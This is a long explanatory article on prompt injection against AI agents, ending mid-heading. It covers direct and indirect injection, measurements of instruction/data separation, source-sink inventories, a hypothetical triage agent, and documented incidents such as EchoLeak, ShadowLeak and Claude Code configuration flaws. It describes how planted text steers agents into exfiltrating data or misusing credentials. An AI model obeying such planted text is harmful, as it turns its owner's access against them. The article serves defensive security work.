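# Treating Model-Generated Code and Retrieved Text as Untrusted Input in Agent Systems

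## Why an agent can be steered by the text it reads

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output causes actions such as sending an email, changing a file or running a command on a server. The model takes text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People use agents to handle mail, search the web and write software, and each of those jobs involves reading text that somebody else wrote. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the agent carries them out with whatever passwords and permissions its owner gave it.

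Software engineers have a long-standing rule to treat outside input as if an attacker had written it. In an agent system, untrusted input means anything that someone other than the owner or user could have written or influenced. That includes retrieved documents and tool results. It also includes code the model writes, because the agent can put untrusted text into the model's input, where it can influence that code.

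### From text to action

A language model can only output text, so other software has to turn that text into actions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The software maintains a context, which is all the text the model receives at one step, from every source, as one sequence. At the start, the context holds only the system prompt, where the developer describes the available tools and sets rules. The software appends the user's request and sends the whole sequence to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. A tool call has no effect until the software reads it and runs the tool. The software then appends the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the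 model outputs a final answer.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's mail and add any meetings to the calendar. On the first pass, the model outputs a call to the mail tool, and the software fetches three messages. On the second pass, the context contains the developer's rules, the user's request and the messages, which may be from people the user has never met. The model then outputs a call that creates a calendar entry, with a date copied from one of the messages. Text that a stranger may have written has shaped the agent's action, which is what the user wanted in this case.

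Retrieved documents enter the context the same way, when the software searches a collection for relevant passages and pastes them in. The software usually marks each piece of text with its role, such as system, user or tool output, and tool results often arrive in a format with labelled fields. But these markers are also text in the same sequence. As Choi and colleagues observe, the context combines instructions and data with no enforced boundary between them.

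### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked to translate some text but followed an instruction inside the text instead. A day later Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and explained that the problem affected real products, because developers were building them on GPT-3 by appending whatever the user typed to a fixed instruction. Within days, people on Twitter had made a recruitment startup's automatic reply bot post text of their choosing.

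In those cases the attacker was the person typing, which makes them direct prompt injection. In the indirect form, someone other than the user supplies the prompt, without needing access to the conversation. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this form in *Not what you've signed up for*, the first systematic study of it. They placed instructions in web pages, emails, documents and source code comments that a system would fetch while working for an innocent user.

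The researchers mainly tested a mock chat application, built on OpenAI models, with tools for searching, reading pages, handling email, consulting an address book and storing notes. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat through a browser sidebar that let the model read the open page, using local files so that nobody else would encounter the planted text. The planted instructions steered the model, and in most cases continued to do so for the rest of the session. Prompts that Bing Chat's filters blocked in the chat box were not blocked when placed in a page. In the mock application, one injected email caused the assistant to send the same injection to the user's contacts. Another injection survived a reset because the model had saved it to the note store and later read it back.

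Greshake and colleagues reported demonstrations on systems that are now old, and they gave no success rates. Their general point is less dated. When a model processes retrieved text, the effect can resemble running a stranger's code.

Some researchers, including Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use one term for both forms. For someone running an agent, the indirect form is usually the harder problem because the user is a victim who did nothing unusual. The stakes for an agent also differ from those for a chatbot. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) classifies harmful output from a chatbot as a content failure and a harmful action by an agent as an authorization failure.

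### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that web developers learned to prevent long ago. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to a database. A website that looks up accounts by user name might carelessly build the command by joining a fixed piece of SQL to the name the visitor typed. The database parses the joined string, using punctuation to separate commands from values. If the typed name contains a quotation mark that closes the value early, the database parses the rest as further commands, and the visitor can delete a table.

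With a parameterised query, the program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database fixes the command's structure before binding the typed name to the placeholder. A name full of quotation marks and SQL keywords therefore can't change that structure, and nobody has to recognise it as malicious. Narisetty and colleagues find the same pattern in other old attacks that confuse data with commands, such as buffer overflows, where attacker data overruns into a program's control state. Engineers contained those attacks with structural barriers, including memory regions that the processor will not execute, rather than with better detection of bad input.

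Willison hoped for a language-model equivalent of parameterized SQL queries, with one parameter for the instruction and another for the data. OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for the two, but injections placed in the data field still worked. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), published four days after he named the problem, Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought the two-parameter fix was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

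Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data. "Please confirm by Friday" is an instruction when a manager sends it to an employee, but it is content to be summarized when the employee asks for a summary of the manager's mail. Because the words are identical, a parser cannot distinguish the two uses. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and instructions can appear anywhere in the input.

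The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by the Centre's technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that the comparison leads security staff to expect a similar fix, which may never exist. A database engine is built to treat commands and values differently. In a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", and training, filtering and marking up data all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it. On this view, an agent's owner has to manage the residual risk through design, and a language model may be the wrong component for a system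 that cannot tolerate that risk.

### How badly models separate instructions from data

In March 2024 Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, turned the complaint into a measurement. They take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a short extra request $x$, the probe, and compare the model's output when the probe sits among the data with its output when the probe sits among the instructions:

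$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\, D\big(g(s,\, x+d),\; g(s+x,\, d)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the model, $D$ measures how much two output distributions differ, and the average is over many triples of task, data and probe. A model that joined its two inputs would score zero, because the position of the probe would make no difference.

Since nobody can compute this quantity directly, Zverev and colleagues used a proxy. Each probe has an answer word that would hardly ever appear by accident. One item asks for the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the paragraph ends with a question about what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the question instead of only analysing it. The score is the share of probes the model leaves unanswered when they appear in the data, counting only probes it answers when they appear in the instructions.

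Across 9,160 items, nine models scored between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B), with GPT-4 at 20.8%. Within model families, the larger or newer model tended to score lower, perhaps because it was better at carrying out both tasks at once. Careful prompting raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, but hundreds of failures remained, and GPT-4 had also generated much of the test material. The same prompting raised the average for the seven open models only from 37.5% to 52.6%. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, raised their average to 95.5%, but it also reduced the share of probes they carried out when they *should* have, from 67.8% to 50.0%.

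The untreated scores are somewhat unfair because the test put the data in the slot for user messages, which developers train models to respond to. The probes were also harmless questions, so the scores do not measure resistance to attack, and all nine models are now several generations old. Newer models resist known attacks far better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes benchmark figures in which attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

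Role markers don't settle how a model treats a passage, because the passage's style can override its tag. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the text never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a conversation containing passages written in the style of a model's own reasoning. Those passages registered as the model's reasoning at 85% with correct tags, 83% without tags, and 85% with tags that attributed everything to the user. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

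One response is to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. In *ASIDE* (2025), Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues rotate the internal vector of every data token by a fixed amount, so that the same word is represented differently as an instruction and as data. Scores for separating the two rose by 12 to 44 percentage points over conventional versions of the same small open models. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

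Whether any such change could bring a guarantee is partly a mathematical question. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. With both equally likely, the lowest achievable error is

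$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{TV}\big)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text produce entirely separate representations and less than 1 if they overlap at all. For single tokens in a conventional model the overlap is plain, since "the" has the same vector wherever it occurs. For the deeper layers, where the model combines tokens in context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. Their theorem therefore rules out a guarantee under stated conditions and leaves open how often attacks succeed. It also exempts systems in which something outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead, and a builder can add such a component today.

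### When the text contains no instruction

Even an agent that perfectly separated instructions from data could be steered by false statements of fact. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should act on that claim if it is true, but if it is false, the claim is the attack. Without independent evidence, the agent cannot tell which it is. A system that rejected every such claim, or cut all dependence on outside text, would also ignore the true ones.

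Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. Running on Llama 3.3 70B, the assistant sent a reply anyway in 49.8% of cases when the email made no claim of authority and in 54.0% when it did. The small gap suggests that the false claim had little effect and that the assistant was mostly failing to stay within the task its user had given it.

Choi and colleagues studied false data that passes for trustworthy data, such as a message that appears to come from a different sender. The agent continues the user's task, but with false information from the attacker. Agent defences that held injected instructions to a success rate of 0.7% or less let false data succeed up to 50.0% of the time. Real attacks seem to be moving in the same direction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective ones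 increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, and concludes that filtering inputs cannot be the only defence.

In the refund case, the agent can verify the approval in the finance system instead of relying on the email, because the email's author could not write to that system.

### Trust follows authorship

How far to trust a piece of text depends on who could have written it. A page on a company wiki should be trusted only as much as the least trusted person who can edit it, however official it sounds. Knowing which tool delivered the text is not enough, because a single result can contain text from more than one source. Choi and colleagues point out that in a result from a mail tool, the mail service supplies the sender's address, while the sender supplies the subject line and the body.

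Text does not become trusted by passing through a model. If a hostile web page can steer a model, it can also steer the model's summary of that page. Narisetty and colleagues therefore class other agents' outputs and stored memory as untrusted. They connect this to Biba's integrity model, an older computer security scheme in which a program that reads low-integrity data drops to the level of that data. David C relays a similar rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues ask that, once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it be *impossible* for that input to trigger a consequential action. They accept that such an agent can no longer do arbitrary tasks.

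The same rule applies to generated code, because code is text that a model outputs. A coding agent reads documentation, bug reports, search results and other people's source files, and any of these can shape what it writes. Greshake and colleagues showed an early form of this with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. A comment planted in a downloaded package influenced Copilot's suggestions once the programmer opened that package in the editor, though the effect was much weaker inside larger applications. Generated code is riskier than a generated summary because it runs with the permissions of whoever started it. If a team would not run an unknown contributor's patch on a machine that holds its passwords, it has the same reason not to run code there that an agent wrote after reading that contributor's bug report.

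## Listing the untrusted inputs and the actions they can reach

If trust in a text depends on who could have written it, the first step in securing an agent is to list every channel that brings text into its context and everyone who can write to each channel. The builder also lists the actions the agent can take, because those actions limit what an attacker can do with planted text.

### Who can write to each channel

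Anyone can publish a web page, and comment sections let strangers add text to pages they do not own. Google's security researchers searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the archive gathers 2 to 3 billion pages a month and that the search covered blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. Google explained that many early matches were harmless because research papers and security articles quote prompt injections to discuss them. SecurityWeek reported that after removing false matches, the team found pranks, search engine manipulation, attempts to keep agents away, helpful guidance and some real attacks. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, which McKerchar treats as an early warning in *Inside the lethal trifecta*,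 an article for the security company Sophos.

Anyone who has the address can send text to an inbox. Outsiders often write to a company's own document collections too, even though documents retrieved from them look safer. For example, a sales database may hold whatever visitors typed into a contact form. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, recounts how researchers used such a form in 2025 to plant instructions for Salesforce's agent.

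Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. The tool's supplier writes the description, and the agent's software puts it into the context so that the model can choose between tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its blog (2026) lists four yes-or-no hints that a supplier can attach to a tool: whether it changes anything, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. Under the standard, the agent's software must treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since nothing guarantees that a tool marked "read-only" only reads.

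A tool can also change after the owner approves it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* contrasts a locally installed tool, whose code the owner can read and pin to one version, with a remote tool, whose operator can change its behaviour at any time. Anthropic advises treating remote tools from outside its reviewed directory as untrusted and running them on fake data first.

Four more channels carry text that looks like the owner's own:

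- Project configuration files come from anyone whose changes enter the project.
- Stored memory comes from the authors of whatever the agent was reading when it saved the note. Microsoft researchers found dozens of companies whose web pages carry buttons that slip hidden instructions into an assistant's memory, as The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* relates. The instructions skew the assistant's later recommendations.
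- Another agent's report inherits the authors of whatever that agent read.
- Generated code likewise inherits the authors of the context. If it installs a package, which is a bundle of other people's code, the package's authors join the list.

### Why an audited connector does not make its data safe

A connector links an agent to a service such as GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. A company's security team may examine the connector, find no malware and approve it, but the connector can then load a README, a software project's introductory file, that a stranger has filled with instructions. Anthropic uses this case to distinguish the risk that any outside resource runs harmful code from the risk that it delivers harmful text. Security teams usually address the first risk by checking signatures, reviewing source code and pinning versions, but this audit doesn't cover the text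 that the resource delivers.

A connector needs two entries in the inventory, one for the program, which the vendor wrote, and one for the data, which comes from everyone who can post to the service. Anthropic recommends scanning the results of network-connected tools as rigorously as web pages, although this is somewhat slower. It prefers live inspection to checking logs afterwards because, once planted text has led an agent to send data away, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

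### Matching sources with sinks

In ordinary software, security engineers trace whether untrusted input can reach a function that does something dangerous. OpenAI described in March 2026 how it applies this source-sink analysis to ChatGPT. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An agent that reads hostile email but can only display a summary gives the attacker a source but almost no sink. The same email is far more dangerous if the agent can also forward messages.

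The analysis matters because sinks are easier to control than sources. A filter on a source has to recognise deceptive text, which OpenAI compares to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Sinks are fewer, and ordinary software can restrict them. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so the payment system caps what any customer can receive, however convincing the story. ChatGPT checks whether information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party, and if so, either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission.

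Tracing a path from an input to an action is harder in an agent than in an ordinary program. An analyst can follow a variable through code line by line, but anything in a model's context can influence anything the model outputs afterwards. Without labels that record the origin of each piece of data, or some other barrier outside the model, the safe assumption is that every input can reach every action.

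The actions that untrusted input can reach differ in how much of the damage an owner can undo. UT Austin's course slides on coding agents, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, put network uploads first because "disclosure has no undo". Pushing code to a shared repository, posting a comment or deploying software comes next, since other people may build on the result. Installing a package runs someone else's code with the user's permissions. Edits inside the working folder need less scrutiny because version control can reverse them.

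Some sinks do not look like actions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison points out that data can leave through any web request, including one that loads an image, or through a link the user clicks. Researchers demonstrated in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that even an email to the user's own inbox can leak data if opening it loads an image from an outside server.

### Two quick tests, and what each misses

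Two published rules offer a quicker first check than a full inventory. One is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three is open to data theft, and GitHub's MCP server once combined them in a single tool. Willison advises removing one of the three rather than relying on a product advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rephrasing an attack until it gets through.

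The ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests that could carry private data. Willison welcomed it because the restriction does not depend on a model's judgement. Injected text can still distort ChatGPT's answers.

The trifecta covers only theft. An agent with no private data and no outside channel can still delete files or corrupt a database. Meta addressed this gap with a broader rule, which takes its name from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for programmers who write browser code that handles untrustworthy input. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

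- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state, meaning alter something such as a file or a record, or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting a fresh context should not run on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or another reliable check has to validate them.

Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant. The assistant can drop A by reading mail only from trusted senders, drop B by running in a test environment with no sensitive data, or drop C by writing only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. For a coding agent that works on internal systems, Meta keeps B and C and filters, by author, everything the agent reads. An agent may also change configuration partway through. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose its outgoing connection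 before it opens internal systems.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule for including changes of state but objected to a diagram that marked every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers *any* sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but the result then depends on how strictly the builder interprets B. For example, a public comment page holds no secrets, so the builder has to decide whether it counts as a sensitive system by judging how much harm a false comment could do.

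Meta also notes that the rule does not prevent lesser effects, such as misinformation in an answer, and that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it.

Counting by session leaves another gap when an agent has memory. Suppose that on Monday an agent reads web pages and private files, and its only possible action is saving notes for itself. On Tuesday it reads only trusted mail and may send replies, but it also loads Monday's notes. Each session seems to have only two properties. The builder catches the problem only by counting the saved notes as a change of state on Monday or as an untrustworthy input on Tuesday.

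### An invented example: the issue-triage agent

A hypothetical agent triages a software project's issues, which are the bug reports and requests that people post on the project's public page. The agent reads each issue, looks up related web pages and the documentation of dependencies (other people's packages that the project uses), and runs the project's tests. It can run shell commands, write to repositories, post public comments and make web requests. It holds a token with write access to 40 repositories, some private. A cloud key is stored in an environment variable, a named value that programs started by the agent can read.

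Each cell in the table gives one harm that the pair allows.

| Source, and who can write to it | Shell | Repository writes | Public comments | Web requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Issue text:** anyone with an account | A stranger's commands run beside the cloud key | A stranger's code enters any of the 40 repositories | Private code appears in a public reply | The cloud key goes to a stranger's server |
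| **Web pages:** the publisher and anyone who can comment | The agent runs a harmful program that a page recommends | Insecure sample code enters the project | The agent posts a dangerous link in the project's name | Details of private code leak through searches and page requests |
| **Dependency documentation:** the package's maintainers, or someone who has taken over their account | A setup step installs a hostile package | The hostile package becomes a dependency and reaches the project's users | The agent recommends the hostile package to people asking for help | The agent sends project data to a service that the documentation names |
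| **Test output:** authors of any code that the tests run | A false error leads the agent to delete files as a repair | The agent removes a security check to make a test pass | A log containing a secret ends up in a comment | The agent sends that log to an outside debugging service |

The entries are examples, and most of the harms listed for one source could also come from another because all four sources enter the same context. The columns also overlap. With an open network connection, the shell can make web requests, and with the token it can write to repositories and post comments. Removing the web tool would therefore achieve little if the shell kept its connection. The token also widens the damage, because someone who writes an issue in one repository may be able to reach the other 39 through the agent.

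Dependency documentation is difficult to treat as untrusted input because its purpose is to give instructions, and a competent agent follows them. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, where a model reviews commands instead of the user. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could protect a user from a package whose ordinary-looking test instructions required a second, malicious package.

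The agent has all three parts of the trifecta. It has access to private data (the key and the private repositories), all four sources are untrusted, and each of the four sinks can carry data out, including writes to a public repository, which everyone can see.

Suppose the owner removes the cloud key, limits the agent to public repositories and moves the token into a separate service that lets the agent use it but never read it. The agent now passes Willison's test because it has nothing private left to steal. But a stranger could still file an issue that gets the agent to put harmful code into every repository the token covers. The agent fails the Rule of Two because it still processes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems and can change them.

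The owner must therefore supervise the agent or remove a property. A has to stay, because the agent's job is to read strangers' issues. The owner could remove B by replacing the token with one that can only add labels and comments in a single repository, and by running the tests on a machine that holds no keys. The agent could still post a misleading comment. The owner could remove C by having the agent draft its comments and code changes for a maintainer to publish. The shell would also have to lose its network connection and write only to a disposable copy of the project.

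The work can be split into two sessions, one that reads issues and a second, more powerful one that writes fixes. Starting the second session with a fresh context helps only if the issue text stays out of it, for instance because a maintainer describes the bug in their own words. Even then, dependency documentation and test output would bring in untrusted text, which is easy to miss without the table.

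### Channels that inventories leave out

A team may list every document its agent reads but forget the files that configure the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads some settings from a file in the project so that a team can share them. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code shows a prompt to confirm whether they trust the folder. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that let an attacker exploit these settings through a malicious project. Anthropic fixed all three before the paper was published.

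Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the first flaw in July 2025. A project's settings could define commands that Claude Code would run automatically with the developer's permissions. According to Anthropic, the commands ran before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the project. Donenfeld and Vanunu say their commands ran just after they answered yes, without the further confirmation that the question had led them to expect. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

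In September they found that a project could approve its own tool servers, so the servers' startup commands ran before the developer had answered. Claude Code version 1.0.111 fixed this, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The October finding was that a settings file could redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server, along with the developer's API key for Anthropic's service, before the developer had made a choice. The attacker could also use the stolen key to open files that the developer's team shared. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists version 2.0.65 as the fix. Until version 1.0.39, plugins for Yarn, a package manager, could also run a project's code before the developer consented, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025).

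In each of these flaws, ordinary startup code read a stranger's file and acted on it without anyone having to mislead the model, so an inventory limited to the model's context would have missed them. Donenfeld and Vanunu observe that reviewers also tend to miss such files, because developers think of settings as metadata rather than as something that runs. Anthropic now advises builders to treat opening a project and loading its configuration like a request from the internet, and not to read or run project settings until the user has accepted the folder.

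Untrusted text can also arrive through the user, because people paste text that others wrote. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and persuaded the colleague to run it in Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on what the user appears to want, and here the request came from the user. When staff later discussed the prompt on Slack, someone noticed that some internal agents read Slack, so the team added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the text.

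Even a click may not come from the user. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that let another browser extension forge a click the assistant accepted as genuine. The forged click could start a built-in task that read the user's mail, documents or calendar. An inventory should therefore list what the user writes separately from what the user passes along, and name any other software that can act in the user's place.

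An injection that reaches an agent's memory can affect later sessions. Anthropic counts as memory a product's memory feature, instruction files, shared work folders and the saved state of scheduled agents, any of which can reload an injection every time the agent starts. McKerchar recommends logging each write to memory as a security event. He ranks injections by how far they spread: those that end with the session, those that survive in one agent's memory, those that pass directly to another agent, and those that enter storage that many agents read.

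Injections can also pass between agents when a main agent delegates reading to sub-agents. This can improve safety if the sub-agent returns only structured facts, because the main agent never sees the raw text. But Anthropic warns that the main agent may trust a sub-agent's output more than a tool result because it came from "us". If the invented triage agent used a sub-agent to summarise issues, the inventory should list those summaries as text that anyone with an account could have influenced.

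## How injected instructions use the agent's credentials

The hypothetical triage agent could put a stranger's code into 40 repositories, even though the stranger had no credentials for any of them. GitHub would accept the change because the agent's token is valid. Programs were misused this way long before language models existed, and the problem has been called the "confused deputy" since 1988.

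### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler was in a directory named SYSX. To track which language features people used, Tymshare had the compiler write to a statistics file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file there.

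The compiler also let each customer name a file to receive debugging output. SYSX contained Tymshare's billing records, and one day a customer supplied the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and let it write debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy asks who was to blame, and the obvious answers don't work. The debugging code was correct when it was written. It became wrong when someone granted the license, and discovering that would have required checking every case in which the compiler wrote a file. The compiler could have refused any output file name in SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the code was written, and some people might have had a legitimate reason to send output there. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed.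 Meanwhile, the system's general rule for opening a file grew to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors".

He attributes the problem to the compiler having permissions from two sources. The customer gave it permission to write to the customer's files, and Tymshare gave it permission to write in SYSX. It should have used the customer's permission for debugging output and Tymshare's for statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which permission to apply.

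Tymshare first let the compiler choose which authority to use for each request. If it asked to open the billing file with the customer's authority, the request would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files needed protection too. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

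### Ambient authority in an agent

Security engineers use the term *ambient authority* for rights that apply to whatever a program does, regardless of who asked for it. Most everyday software runs this way. A program that someone starts on a laptop can usually open every file that person can open. A coding agent started on the same laptop inherits those rights, and so does each command it runs, unless something restricts them.

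The roles in an agent system closely match those in Hardy's story. The attacker corresponds to the customer, who lacks access to the target, and the agent corresponds to the compiler, which has it. The planted text corresponds to the file name, and the service that receives the tool call corresponds to the operating system. That service checks whether the credential is genuine and whether it covers the request. Both checks pass, and nothing in the request shows that a stranger's email prompted it.

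This flaw is harder to fix in an agent than it was in the compiler. Tymshare's customer controlled a single value in a slot reserved for it, whereas text in a model's context can influence any later tool call. Tymshare's first fix also relied on the compiler to choose the right authority for each write, which it could do because its programmers knew in advance what each write was for. A model given the same choice would make it after reading the attacker's text. Since models do not reliably separate instructions from data, software outside the model has to decide whose authority an action may use.

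In a typical attack, an outsider plants instructions in content that the agent will read while working for its owner. The agent follows them and makes a tool call with rights it already holds. The call either moves private data to a place the attacker can read or does damage directly, for example by deleting a file or changing a program. The attacker never has to log in, so alarms for stolen passwords or unfamiliar logins may not go off.

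The damage depends a good deal on whether the attacker only steers the agent or obtains a copy of a credential, such as a key. An attacker who steers the agent can use only its tools, and only while it is running under their influence, whereas one who has the key may be able to use it from another computer, for anything it permits, until the owner cancels it. This is one reason attackers so often target keys when they attack coding agents.

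### Where credentials lie within reach

An agent's owner may think of its credentials as the ones they deliberately gave it. The agent can often reach several others:

- Environment variables commonly hold database passwords and service keys. A script that the agent writes and runs can usually read them, even if they have nothing to do with its task.
- Configuration files hold passwords for cloud tools and databases, either in the user's home folder or next to a project's code. An agent with general permission to read files can usually read these as well.
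- Cloud identity services issue short-lived credentials to programs on a rented machine, which saves the owner from storing a permanent key there. Generated code running on that machine can often request them too.
- Build systems supply tokens to the machines that test and publish software. Microsoft (2026) lists repository tokens, cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and keys for outside services among the things such a machine may receive.
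- Browser sessions keep a user logged in after they have typed a password. An agent that controls the browser can act as that user on any site where the session is still open.
- Connected accounts let an assistant read mail or documents through a permission the user granted earlier. The model may never see the token, but its tool calls still carry the token's authority.

These places need different precautions. Hiding a token from the model prevents the model from copying it, but the model can still cause it to be used. Tymshare lost its billing records even though Hardy's compiler never disclosed a password.

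The agent's own software can also create new copies of a secret. Claude Code lets a developer approve a command and choose not to be asked about it again. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports an investigation by the security company Apiiro into what these saved approvals can expose. Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets, including database passwords, API keys and SSH credentials (used to log in to remote machines), across 1,994 public repositories. Nobody had to inject an instruction to put them there, and an attacker could read them without going through an agent.

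### Assistants connected to mail and files

The security company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on an organisation's mail and documents. An outsider could send an email containing instructions, which Copilot would follow using its own access to the organisation's content. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a controlled test in which Copilot retrieved data from outside the malicious email and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe. The user did not have to click on anything.

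Copilot already had several defences, including a filter for injected prompts and restrictions on outgoing links. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, the final request went out through another Microsoft service that Copilot was permitted to contact. Copilot and that service therefore both used their legitimate authority on behalf of an attacker who had none. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while it is rated 7.5 on the same scale in the US government's vulnerability database. Microsoft fixed the flaw in the service it hosts, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that users did not need to take further action.

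ShadowLeak was a similar flaw in Deep Research, the ChatGPT agent that browses the web and compiles reports. It affected users who had connected the agent to Gmail. A crafted email contained instructions the user could not see. Following them, the agent used its access to the mailbox to find sensitive data, then sent the data to the attacker by including it in a web address that it visited. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

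In ShadowLeak, the research agent sent the outgoing request from the provider's side. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the theft might therefore leave no trace in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on an employer's computers.

An attacker can even supply the credential. Anthropic describes an outside report of such an attack on Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork kept the user's passwords outside the virtual machine where Claude worked and limited which internet addresses the machine could contact, but it had to allow Anthropic's own service. In the report, a malicious file in the user's work folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account.

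Claude used the user's permission to read the folder. The network rule checked only the destination, which was legitimate, so it allowed the upload. Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine. Keeping the owner's passwords away from an agent is valuable, but this attacker wanted the files and didn't need the passwords.

### Coding agents in build pipelines

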